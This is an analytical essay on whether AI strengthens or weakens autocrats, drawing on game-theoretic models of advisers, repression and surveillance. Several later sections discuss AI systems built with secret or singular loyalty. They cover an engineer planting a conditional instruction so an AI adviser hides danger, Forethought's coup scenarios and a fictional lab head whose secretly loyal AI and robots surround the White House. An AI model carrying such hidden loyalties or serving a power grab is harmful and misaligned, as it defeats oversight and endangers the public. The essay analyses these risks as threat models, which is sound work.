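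Automated force may thus greatly benefit a ruler who mainly fears that conscripts will refuse to shoot. But it could leave a ruler who mainly fears his senior commanders worse off, unless he can divide control of the machines among people who do not trust one another. Dividing control would make a coup harder, but it would also let more people block an order.

### Why armies may still need people

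Predictions of automated armies have repeatedly failed. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that the weakness of earlier technology is only part of the reason. AI works well in business because companies have plenty of data, repeated tasks and fairly settled goals. These conditions depend on institutions such as shared technical standards and enforceable contracts, which war tends to disrupt.

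Lindsay divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action. In his account, the AI of 2023 mainly automated prediction, by which he means filling in missing information, such as whether an image shows a tank. Judgement, which he considers a human task, means deciding what matters and what risks are worth taking. As prediction gets easier, good data and good judgement become more valuable. For a ruler, this would mean that automation gives more leverage to the people who supply them, in line with the second prediction about AI.

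His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project in the 1980s and argued that nobody could specify the software correctly without knowing what an enemy would do, or test it realistically before a war. Military software usually became reliable because people fixed it in the field, and the armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

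Lindsay also tests war against eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks suited to machine learning, including clear inputs and outputs, large data sets, measurable goals and a situation that does not change quickly. He finds that war meets few of them, although armies tolerate a fair amount of error.

Lindsay's argument that machines cannot exercise judgement is weaker than it was in 2023. He calls artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction", but AI systems have since become much better at long tasks that require planning and background knowledge. This progress does less to weaken his points about unreliable data and untested situations, because a more capable system can still be wrong about an enemy who has changed tactics.

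Lindsay himself notes that many drones and other weapons already had fully automated engagement modes in 2023. Armies were using automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before striking a target. Drone swarms, uncrewed submarines and robotic aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted ones were still prototypes. Machines have therefore gone further in taking over firing than any other military job, at least in limited settings. Armies are still far from operating without people, because even a weapon that can strike by itself needs someone to deploy, supply and repair it.

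Lindsay's argument about war applies less well to policing a capital city. A government knows its own streets, can collect years of camera footage and identity records, and faces protesters who usually lack weapons that could disable its machines. Police also do much of the same work every day, which produces the examples needed for machine learning. Automation could therefore replace riot police before it replaces soldiers at the front. A ruler might then depend less on the forces that control crowds but still need an army that could overthrow him.

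Coups are much harder to predict than crowds because they are rare, plotters try to make each one a surprise, and their success often depends on which orders people regard as legitimate. An automated palace guard might receive contradictory orders from two officers with valid codes. Somebody would have to decide in advance whose orders counted, and a plotter would gain more by recruiting a person who could change that decision than by recruiting a regiment.

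## Watching elites and replacing their advice

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) argues that the key to a dictatorship's fate is how information flows inside it. Even a ruler with automated guards has to find out which ministers are plotting against him, and he also needs competent administration and advice, such as a warning that the war he is planning is a mistake. AI could help with both, but a system that gives excellent advice on irrigation may be useless for finding conspirators.

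### Why threatened rulers choose weaker advisers

Able subordinates are more useful to a ruler but also better placed to betray him. Egorov and Sonin modelled this loyalty-competence trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits as the first such model. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two, explains that competent people notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner. A leader prefers loyalty more strongly when his position is weaker and when he is more afraid of what will happen to him after losing power. In the last months of the Second World War, for example, Hitler replaced professional commanders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party.

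Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a related model in which the adviser's only job is to warn the ruler. The ruler is vulnerable with probability q. He can choose a safe policy, which is costly, or a risky one, which is free, and he loses power only if he takes the risky one while vulnerable. The adviser judges the ruler's situation correctly with probability θ, his competence. If he sees danger, he can report it and earn a wage w, or he can say that all is well. If he lies and the ruler falls, the opposition pays him a reward R. If he lies and the ruler survives, he suffers a punishment π. He lies if

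R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π).

A competent adviser will lie for a smaller reward than a less competent one because he is more certain that the ruler will fall and be unable to punish him. The ruler does not know the reward the adviser would get, R, which depends on how well the adviser gets on with the opposition.

The table gives an example in which the ruler is vulnerable one time in four, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. Rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2, so small ones are common and large ones are rare. The last column shows what would happen if the adviser never lied.

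| Adviser's accuracy (θ) | Reward that makes lying worthwhile | Chance he hides a danger he sees | Ruler's chance of losing power | Same, if the adviser never lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | under 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 26% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 41% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 61% | 15% | 0% |

The safest human adviser is right about 80 percent of the time. The ruler will usually want someone a little more accurate, because a poor adviser raises many false alarms, and each one leads him to adopt the safe policy needlessly. But the more he stands to lose, the less competent an adviser he wants. If losing office would be five times as bad for him as adopting the safe policy, he chooses an adviser who is right about 87 percent of the time. If it would be ten times as bad, he chooses one who is right about 84 percent of the time. The drop is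 small with these numbers, but its direction is the same throughout Egorov and Sonin's model.

### How repression worsens advice

Egorov and Sonin then let the ruler affect how much he has to lose. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives the winner a reputation for killing rivals. Whoever overthrows him later will probably execute him too, for fear that he might return and kill again. He therefore has more to lose, so he appoints less able advisers and makes worse decisions. He also has no reason to spare the next rival, because his reputation is already ruined. Egorov and Sonin call this condition degenerate autocracy.

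The model also allows a milder kind of autocracy, in which winners spare losers because they expect to be spared if they lose power themselves. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once. The milder kind is possible only under some conditions, whereas the violent kind is always possible, because a ruler who expects to be executed whatever he does gains nothing by showing mercy.

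Vladimir Putin is the main example. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* quotes Egorov as calling the economic policies of Putin's first term relatively sound. Putin later gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 he ignored experts who did not support it. The case fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody can stop an unrestrained ruler from making mistakes. Francisco Franco seems to be a counterexample, because he brought technocrats into the Spanish government in 1957, two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then. They also cite five empirical studies that found the trade-off between loyalty and competence in different settings, though these do not test the whole cycle.

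In the model, more effective repression leads rulers outside the milder kind of autocracy to appoint less able advisers, because a safer future makes holding on to office more valuable. This implies that if AI made it easier to eliminate rivals, these rulers would get worse advice from people and have more reason to want it from a machine.

### An adviser without ambitions

With a capable AI adviser that had no interests of its own, a ruler would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence. His odds would be those in the last column of the table. At 95 percent accuracy, his chance of losing power would be just over 1 percent, compared with 7 percent with the safest human adviser.

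But someone has to configure the system, and that person may have ties to the opposition. Suppose an engineer can set it to report that all is well whenever it detects serious danger. He doesn't need to understand politics, because the system detects the danger for him, so the formula treats him as an adviser with 95 percent accuracy. He will tamper with the system for any reward above 1.8, and the ruler's chance of losing power returns to 11 percent. If nobody can trace the tampering, the engineer keeps his wage even when the ruler survives. He will then do it for any reward above 1, and the ruler's risk rises to 16 percent, higher than with any of the human advisers in the table.

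An engineer who can only fix the adviser's answer in advance, regardless of circumstances, is much less dangerous. The ruler is safe three times in four, so the engineer would want a reward of at least 16 to act against him. The trade-off therefore moves to the people who configure the adviser, and how bad it is depends on whether they can plant a conditional instruction, a form of secret loyalty, without the ruler finding out.

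Engineers may be more or less tempted than viziers. They probably have fewer ties to rival factions, which would lower R. But Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, attributes the trade-off between loyalty and competence to what subordinates could get elsewhere, and good engineers could get a lot.

Egorov and Sonin remark that a ruler who relies on information someone else obtained privately is in effect sharing power with that person. The adviser has real authority, even if the ruler keeps formal authority. By this standard too, whoever configures a system the ruler cannot check belongs to his inner circle.

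The ruler could protect himself by consulting more than one AI system. When Egorov and Sonin add a second adviser with independent information to their model, each adviser needs a larger reward to betray the ruler, because neither can count on the other to join in. The ruler can then risk appointing more competent advisers. Two AI systems would give him the same protection only if different people configured them and those people did not trust each other. A single engineer could corrupt two copies of the same model, so using copies would not protect him.

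Even with perfect advice, a ruler cannot do all the administration himself. A loyal cousin who runs a ministry with AI advice is a safe choice as long as the system helps only with budgets and irrigation. A general-purpose system could also help him judge how weak the ruler's position is. If it raised the accuracy of his judgment from 60 to 95 percent, the chance that he would hide a danger would rise from under 1 percent to 41 percent, unless family ties made him less open to offers than the advisers in the example. A ruler who gave all his ministers capable AI advisers might make them as dangerous as competent ministers.

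Even a system nobody has tampered with may give bad advice. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of four language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, that used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when the researchers asked in the country's dominant language rather than in English. The researchers suspect that state control of the media influences the models through their training text. The audit did not test advice to governments, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a ruler who asks such a system in his own language how the country is doing may get an answer shaped by his own propaganda.

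### Repression and hidden discontent

AI could also help a ruler find out who is disloyal. Feldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that it helps autocrats with principal-agent loyalty problems, which arise when subordinates have their own aims and their superior cannot fully observe them. A feared ruler mostly sees pretended loyalty, a problem the political economist Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998 as the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less they dare to say what they think, so he knows less about them and has more reason to feel insecure.

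Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) begin *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with Ceaușescu, whose shock at the jeering crowd in Bucharest suggests he did not know how unpopular he was. They accept that repression hides discontent but question whether it always makes a ruler less secure, because it also makes his security forces quicker and easier to use.

In their model, a ruler is popular with probability p. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability f, which rises with repression. After hearing cheers, the ruler and the opposition both put the chance that he is popular at

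p / [p + (1 − p)f].

He can then call out his forces, which keeps him in power at a cost, or hold them back and risk a challenge that succeeds if he is unpopular. In the table, p is 0.4, holding office is worth 1, and the opposition does not challenge him if it is at least 60 percent sure that he is popular.

| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (f) | Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | Value of office after calling out his forces | What happens |
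|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 69% | 0.2 | The opposition believes the cheers, and he is safe |
| Moderate | 60% | 53% | 0.4 | He takes the risk, the opposition challenges him, and he falls 47% of the time |
| High | 90% | 43% | 0.8 | He calls out his forces and survives |

In this example, Wintrobe's conclusion holds when a ruler moves from low to moderate repression, but not from moderate to high. A very repressive ruler does not know whether he is popular, but he can safely act as if he is unpopular.

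Gehlbach and colleagues stress that the opposition's beliefs matter as much as the ruler's. A partly rigged election can change what the opposition believes. If the moderately repressive ruler arranges to win about 74 percent of the time when he is unpopular, and always when he is popular, a victory is just credible enough to keep the opposition at home, and his chance of surviving rises from 53 to 88 percent. Such elections can lead him to choose more repression if a repressive apparatus is moderately hard to build, and less if it is easy.

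Privately learning from an AI system whether he was popular would also help this ruler, but only to a limited extent. He would not call out his forces every time he was unpopular, because people would then take their absence as proof that he was popular, and he would be tempted to bluff by keeping them back. Working through this extension with the same numbers gives him a 79 percent chance of survival, which is better than 53 percent but worse than with the rigged election. This assumes that the system is accurate, which is difficult to achieve if repression has also distorted its training data.

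### Repression and training data

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression distorts the data used to train AI. Citizens who fear punishment censor themselves, so their writing reveals less about what they think, and a system trained on it performs worse. An earlier abstract of the work, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls this a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

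Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that Yang tested the argument on censorship by scoring 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in political crises, when censors need it most, because people wrote things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding data from the same censored source barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

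Yang's result implies that a repressive government benefits from free speech abroad. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that political discussion inside China uses coded language that may not resemble posts on foreign platforms, so data from those platforms is only partly useful.

A commenter on Farrell's post objects that the Chinese government has survived since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, relying on local officials and informants, and may not need better data now. That is a fair point about survival, but a ruler who wants AI to replace those officials and informants does need the data. A stronger reason for caution is that Yang's experiment predates current AI. Today's language models are trained on a vast range of uncensored text and can probably recognise a veiled complaint much better than the company's model could. But they cannot recover opinions that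 people never expressed, so they would solve only part of the problem.

### Why plotters are hard to find

Ministers and generals have more reason than ordinary citizens to hide what they think, since a careless remark can end their careers or get them killed. They are also better able to hide it. They can meet in private houses, send messages through relatives and have their own staff search for microphones. Some of them run the agencies that collect the ruler's information. Yang's solution is also unavailable, because there is no uncensored forum abroad where large numbers of generals write what they think of the ruler.

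Elites are easier to watch in other respects. There are few of them, so a ruler can follow each one closely. Plotters must also act, and repression distorts actions less than speech. A general can fake enthusiasm at a meeting, but he cannot easily move a brigade without fuel orders and radio traffic. An AI system that compares such records might detect preparations for a coup even if every officer sounded loyal. It would find much less evidence if the plot consisted of five politburo members agreeing how to vote.

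A system would also have few examples to learn from. Yang had 10 million posts, whereas Svolik found only 205 cases worldwide in more than sixty years of insiders removing a leader. Failed plots provide more examples, but conspiracies in one regime may look nothing like those in another.

A further problem is that plotters are rare, so most of the officials an AI system flags may be loyal. Suppose that four of a ruler's 200 senior officials are plotting, and that the system detects 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal officials. It flags about 13 people, of whom ten are loyal. Wrongly arresting ten members of his ruling coalition harms a ruler far more than wrongly arresting ten shopkeepers, because he loses support he needs and the remaining members learn that loyalty does not protect them. In Boix and Svolik's terms, the arrests lower the reward an ally can expect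 for supporting him. He would do better to use the list to decide whom to watch more closely or move to another post, which is still valuable but requires human investigators he trusts.

Better information can also flow from the ruler to his allies. Boix and Svolik found that allies who could check the accounts rebelled by mistake less often. Gilli and Li (2021), however, conclude that a dictator behaves well partly to keep up a good reputation, and that this works only while the people who could replace him are unsure what he is really like. Once they know, he has nothing to gain by pretending. If AI analysis of a ruler's speeches, appointments and spending revealed to his allies what he was really like, he might treat them worse, and they would have to rely on their power to remove him.

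### Disinformation aimed at elites

A ruler who cannot find the plotters can still make plotting harder. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) tracked online disinformation in 81 autocracies between 2000 and 2014. Autocrats whose regimes used it more actively were more likely to stay in office. Yoo and Moon argue that disinformation helps a ruler silence opposition elites, deter them from mobilising and justify purging them.

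The direction of the result supports their argument, but the result does not establish that disinformation kept these rulers in power. A ruler who already controls his elites can more easily organise a disinformation campaign, so a ruler's security might lead to disinformation. If rulers instead turn to disinformation when they feel threatened, the comparison would understate its effect. Longer survival does not show whether the disinformation influenced elites or the public, since calming the public also keeps a ruler in office longer. The data end in 2014, well before AI could produce convincing fake voices and video.

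Such fakes could damage the trust that plotters need. If a ruler's security service regularly phoned officers in their colleagues' voices and invited them to join invented plots, an officer who received a real invitation would have good reason to report it in case it was a test. In the earlier example, a plot among three officers had a 73 percent chance of staying secret if each had a 10 percent chance of informing. If the fake invitations raised each officer's chance of informing to 50 percent, the plot's chance of staying secret would drop to about 13 percent. No documented case of this is known, and officers could respond by conspiring only in person.

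### Surveillance in many hands

The army, the police, the party and the intelligence service may each have their own surveillance systems, though the discussion so far has assumed that the ruler himself controls surveillance. One recent hypothesis is that digital surveillance makes coups less likely but worsens conflict between factions, because the tools have become more powerful and more widely held.

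Recordings that elites make of one another could easily both deter coups and fuel rivalry between factions. A general who wants to overthrow the ruler usually needs help from another agency, and he may not ask for it if that agency can record him. The same recordings are useful in disputes over budgets or promotions, so each faction would collect compromising material on the others and try to keep its own files secret. The ruler could then settle their disputes and play them off against each other, but he would receive evidence that each side had selected, or perhaps forged, to harm its rivals.

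This conflict would also make the regime's other work harder. Ministries that expect their rivals to use any shared record against them will share fewer records, and an AI adviser that depends on those records will give worse advice. A ruler might therefore become safer from coups but govern less competently, as he does when he appoints weak viziers. Félix, Duarte and colleagues observe in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that there is still no comprehensive theory of how AI affects the survival of autocracies, and that most models leave out how little the ruler, his coalition and the opposing factions know.

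If the ruler instead puts all surveillance under one office, he ends the competition between factions, but the head of that office learns more about his weaknesses than anyone else. The office head is then like the perfectly accurate adviser in the first table, who hides a danger 61 percent of the time. Other elites would also fear what he knows. Beria's colleagues in the Politburo had good reason to worry about this, and they eliminated him after he had run the Soviet secret police for years. Automating such an office could replace thousands of informants, but the ruler would still have to decide who could read the files.

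## Who controls the AI systems and whether the systems obey

A ruler who replaces his secret police with software no longer has to keep the police loyal, but anyone who can alter the software or switch it off can still harm him. He also needs the software to do what he tells it. No autocrat has yet relied on AI alone to stay in power, so researchers have studied these problems mainly through scenarios.

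### Taking power with fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a democracy or an autocracy. It assumes AI far more advanced than any available in 2025. Such AI could outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that can replace soldiers. The paper identifies singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access as the dangers.

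AI systems with singular loyalty, meaning that they obey only one person, reduce the number of people he needs to carry out his orders. A general who plans a coup today has to win over soldiers, and a president who wants to ignore the courts needs officials who will help him. Either could manage without these people if AI systems loyal only to him did their work. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies. This is the strongest form of the prediction that AI frees leaders from needing elite cooperation.

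A person needs fewer accomplices to seize power if AI systems are secretly loyal to him. Even someone outside the chain of command could take over an army if its machines were secretly loyal to him. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely people to build in such loyalty. In 2025 it thought that secretly doing so in a prominent system would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. If AI systems did the research, an executive might need no human help, and each generation of systems could make the next one loyal to him.

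Exclusive access means a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else, so they need fewer planners, hackers and weapons engineers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. He expects a leader would mostly use it to get loyal systems into the army and government. Military robots that openly obeyed the leader could be enough without brilliant strategy.

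A ruler could use all three against his allies, and an ally could use them against his ruler.

| | Ruler against his allies | Ally against his ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Dismisses commanders and ministers once machines that obey him do their staff's work | Builds a force that obeys the commander who runs it |
| Secret loyalty | Has other agencies' systems obey him without their heads knowing | Supplies the ruler with guards that obey the supplier |
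| Exclusive access | Gets better advice than any faction that might oppose him | Keeps the best system and gives the ruler a weaker one |

In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the American government puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems make every later system secretly loyal to him, including those the armed forces deploy. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The president had come to depend on Reeves for all his AI, and nobody else knew enough to check Reeves's work.

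A plotter would not need to control the whole army. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on the lack of open resistance to make this believable. Davidson, who told AXRP that he finds this argument fairly compelling, concludes that secret control of 10 percent of military AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming the systems to stand still when authority is in dispute would help whoever moved first, even though it looks safe.

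### Where control of a system lies

Several groups can affect whether an AI system works and whom it serves. The table separates the power to stop a system from the power to redirect it. Its entries are conjecture, and a real system could combine or divide these roles differently.

| Point of control | Who holds it | Can they stop the system? | Can they make it serve someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
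| Chips and electricity | Chip makers, power companies, data-centre owners | At once by cutting the power, slowly by withholding chips | No |
| Training | Developers and their executives | Not the copies already running | Yes, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Updates | People who approve and install new versions | Yes | Yes |
| Authorisation | Holders of the codes needed to give orders | Yes, by refusing or revoking access | Yes, immediately |
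| Maintenance | Technicians | Gradually | Only if they can also change the software |

Rulers have more to fear from the people in charge of a security system's training, updates and authorisation than from the company that supplies its electricity. A power cut would have a faster and more visible effect, but it would only disable the system. A person with the authorisation codes can disable it or use it to arrest people.

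A ruler can require several people to approve orders to his autonomous weapons, as Forethought suggests for large groups of them. If *n* people hold codes and *k* of them must agree, then *k* people acting together can use the force, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With five holders and a threshold of one, a single traitor can seize the force, but blocking an order takes all five. With a threshold of three, it takes three people to seize the force and three to block it. With a threshold of five, a conspiracy needs all five, but any one of them can block an order. Raising the threshold therefore makes the weapons harder to steal but easier to obstruct. If the ruler holds the only code, nobody else can block his orders, but anyone who obtains the code controls the whole force.

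A ruler who buys AI from several suppliers may also not realise that a single developer could control all of it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, but warns that this does little good if all the suppliers used one developer's AI to design their products.

### Four tests of leverage

How much a group can demand from a ruler depends on whether it can stop the AI system, whether he can replace the group, whether its members can act together, and whether they can use the disruption to take power.

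The first two tests are best applied together. If a foreign supplier stops delivering chips and a ruler's data centres then lose 2 percent of their remaining chips each month, systems that need 80 percent of the original chips will work properly for about 11 months. A ruler who can find another supplier in eight months has little to fear. One who needs 18 months would go seven months without a reliable system, and would probably concede a good deal to avoid that. If a group can stop the system at once, the ruler has no time to replace it before it fails.

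Coordination matters because people who together hold a large share of power may be unable to use it together, as Kaire argued about allies in general. Three engineers who trust one another and could stop a system are a greater threat than a hundred who could each slow it down slightly.

The ability to govern is the hardest test to pass. Davidson told AXRP that after a military coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction was so widespread that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the force to take over, but they couldn't govern without the cooperation of many people who refused to give it. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing those people. In Boix and Svolik's terms, this would lower the share of power needed to govern, which would help plotters as well as rulers.

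The next table applies the tests to three people or organisations a ruler might depend on.

| Test | Security chief | Laboratory head | Foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the system? | At once, if he controls authorisation | Can withhold updates, but may be unable to stop copies the state runs itself | Slowly by withholding chips, or at once if it runs the system from abroad |
| Can the ruler replace it? | Yes, unless the chief acts first | Only slowly, if few people understand the system | Depends on whether rivals sell something similar |
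| Can its members act together? | Yes, if a few officers are enough | Needs senior staff, unless AI has replaced them | Yes, if the company and its home government agree |
| Can it govern? | Possibly, with support from the army and ministries | Only with armed force or an ally who has it | No, but it can help a local faction |

The security chief is the most dangerous of the three if he controls authorisation, because he already commands force and knows the other elites' secrets. Automation could strengthen or weaken him. According to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Journal of Democracy, 2025; republished in Portuguese as *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China*, 2026), police in Chinese cities increasingly work in command centres, watching AI-filtered data on screens. Officers used this data to command and coordinate police units, but large language models are taking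 over that job. A chief who controls such a centre needs fewer officers to join him in a plot, but if the ruler's own office controls it, the chief's units may no longer wait for his orders.

The head of an AI laboratory has no soldiers, and the same lack has so far kept arms manufacturers from seizing power. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons company that had staged a coup itself. He explained that the weapons needed soldiers, whom the army had trained, and that several companies would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one developer's AI designed all the weapons, that developer would not need to conspire with other companies.

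The ruler may also not know how capable the laboratory's best system is. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them, which may never release some of them. They worry that power could accumulate undetected and disrupt democracies. An autocrat would face a similar problem if a company kept a better AI than the one it sold him, although he could send inspectors without asking a court. The inspectors would need the expertise to recognise what they saw, and many people with that expertise might work for the company.

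A foreign company can do serious damage to a government without being able to replace it. Its leverage is greatest when it can offer its AI system to a domestic rival who has the support of officers and officials. Davidson's main example of a company-backed coup, in his discussion with AXRP, was an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country to further its business interests. The officers governed the country, so the company did not have to. A ruler should therefore judge a foreign supplier partly by which of his own allies it deals with.

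### New elites who depend on the leader

People with technical power may still obey the leader. Kaire argues that when new sources of wealth or influence emerge, leaders can use them to bring in new allies and so weaken established elites. He expects AI to have this effect if the new elites owe their success to their relationship with the leader.

*The Road to Repression*, a book on economic liberalisation in autocracies, argues that liberalisation can strengthen business people and opposition leaders outside the regime, so party officials and officers see it as a threat. A leader who faces strong elites has to compensate them, often by repressing the opposition. To win the party elite's acceptance of reform, for example, Mexico's presidents cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated. Leaders who face weak elites do not need to compensate them. Applied to AI, this suggests that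 a ruler with powerful generals cannot simply replace them with technology entrepreneurs. He may first have to compensate the generals for accepting the newcomers, perhaps with more repression of people outside the regime.

Kaire considers China the most relevant case. He writes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and that the state promotes AI firms that fit Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Other sources support most of the underlying facts, but not all of these sources support his interpretation.

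The ally is Ding Xuexiang, the commission's director according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancements* (2025). He became Xi's chief of staff in 2017, according to the South China Morning Post, and had earlier spent 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai. But Ding also belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body. His appointment gave oversight of AI to a leading member of the established elite who is close to Xi, so it does not show a new elite displacing the old one. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, reads it as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. Both interpretations could be correct if Xi delegates to people who depend on him.

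The commission also shares responsibility for AI with several ministries, although the Asia Society describes it as the top institution focused specifically on science and technology policy. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* suggests that American negotiators talk to, among others, the science ministry about research, the industry ministry about applications and standards, and the foreign ministry about international governance. An official who wanted to block a policy would probably still have ministries in which to do it.

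Well-documented cases show that the Chinese state can discipline technology entrepreneurs and their companies, but most of these cases concern finance, transport and social media rather than the developers of advanced AI. In 2020, officials derailed the stock-market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and Fortune (2025) notes that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had largely kept a low profile since. After the ride-hailing company DiDi listed its shares in New York, regulators retroactively declared that it had needed a cybersecurity review, blocked its app and suspended new registrations. DiDi eventually delisted. The Asia Society also reports that a fund controlled by the internet regulator owns small stakes, known as golden shares, in ByteDance and Weibo, which it acquired through government pressure.

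Xi has also shown favour to some AI entrepreneurs. In February 2025 he met dozens of business leaders at a symposium in Beijing. Footage described by CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, showed Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, there. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reads Liang's presence as evidence that the government has made AI central to its national strategy. It adds that observers took Ma's return as a signal that strict regulation was giving way to support. This is consistent with elites' fortunes depending on the leader's approval. However, attending a symposium gives an entrepreneur no say over promotions in the army or the Party. The event was also not limited to AI, since one of the six business leaders who spoke makes animal feed.

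State support also does not always create loyalty to the top leader. The Carnegie Endowment describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation in Chinese AI, with initiatives by both central and local governments. An entrepreneur who got land, money and first customers from a provincial party secretary may feel indebted to the secretary rather than to Xi. Kaire himself says nobody yet knows how far the new elites will become an alternative base of support.

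The case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, suggests that this dependence rests partly on coercion. Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced that it was buying the start-up. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities then said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March 2026, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country.

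The founders evidently had somewhere else to go, but the state could stop them from leaving. In selectorate theory's terms, this lets a ruler retain technical elites with smaller rewards, because they cannot easily take a better offer. An exit ban keeps them in the country, but it cannot make them work well or reveal whether the system they built for the ruler has a secret loyalty.

### Technicians as a new inner circle

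The opposite prediction starts from how hard it is to replace the people who run an essential system. In the earlier calculation, ten irreplaceable people cost the ruler 40 percent of his revenue. The people who run such a system may also become harder to replace over time. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI becomes harder to withdraw as it becomes part of the basic functions of government. A ruler who could have changed suppliers in the first year may find by the tenth that his courts, tax offices and police all depend on a single supplier.

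Like the ruler's old allies, technicians could then withdraw something he needs, and they would know things about his government that he did not. Unlike a general, though, an engineer rarely has subordinates who would follow him into a rebellion. A ruler could also try to train replacements in secret, or buy a second system and keep the two technical teams apart.

A larger threat to technicians is that AI could do their work too. Forethought expects that once AI can develop AI, companies could replace their human researchers, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with access to the most advanced systems. The technicians' leverage would then be temporary, and they might well expect to lose it. By the earlier formula, the cost of ten such people rises from 40 to 70 percent of revenue if each expects a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a machine in every round. Technicians might therefore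 be most expensive, and most tempted to act, shortly before AI replaces them.

The two predictions about AI could both be right at different times. Technicians might gain influence while rulers still need people to build and maintain AI, then lose it to whoever controls the AI systems that take over this work. A ruler who controls those systems would become more independent. If the head of the laboratory controls them instead, the ruler would face one powerful rival rather than hundreds of engineers with limited power. Nobody has observed this sequence, and it assumes that AI takes over physical maintenance as well as research.

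### Whether the systems would obey

China's leaders have begun to stress control over AI itself. Ding said in a speech in April 2026 that AI must remain safe, controllable and under human control, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking to scientists in July, warned of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans should have control, which is what matters for a bargain among elites.

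Chinese AI products, from chatbots to autonomous vehicles and robots, already have censorship built in, according to a National Endowment for Democracy event summary. This censorship makes a system follow the official line, but it does not make the system loyal to a particular leader. If a rival took over the Party and changed the line, developers could adapt the same systems to serve him.

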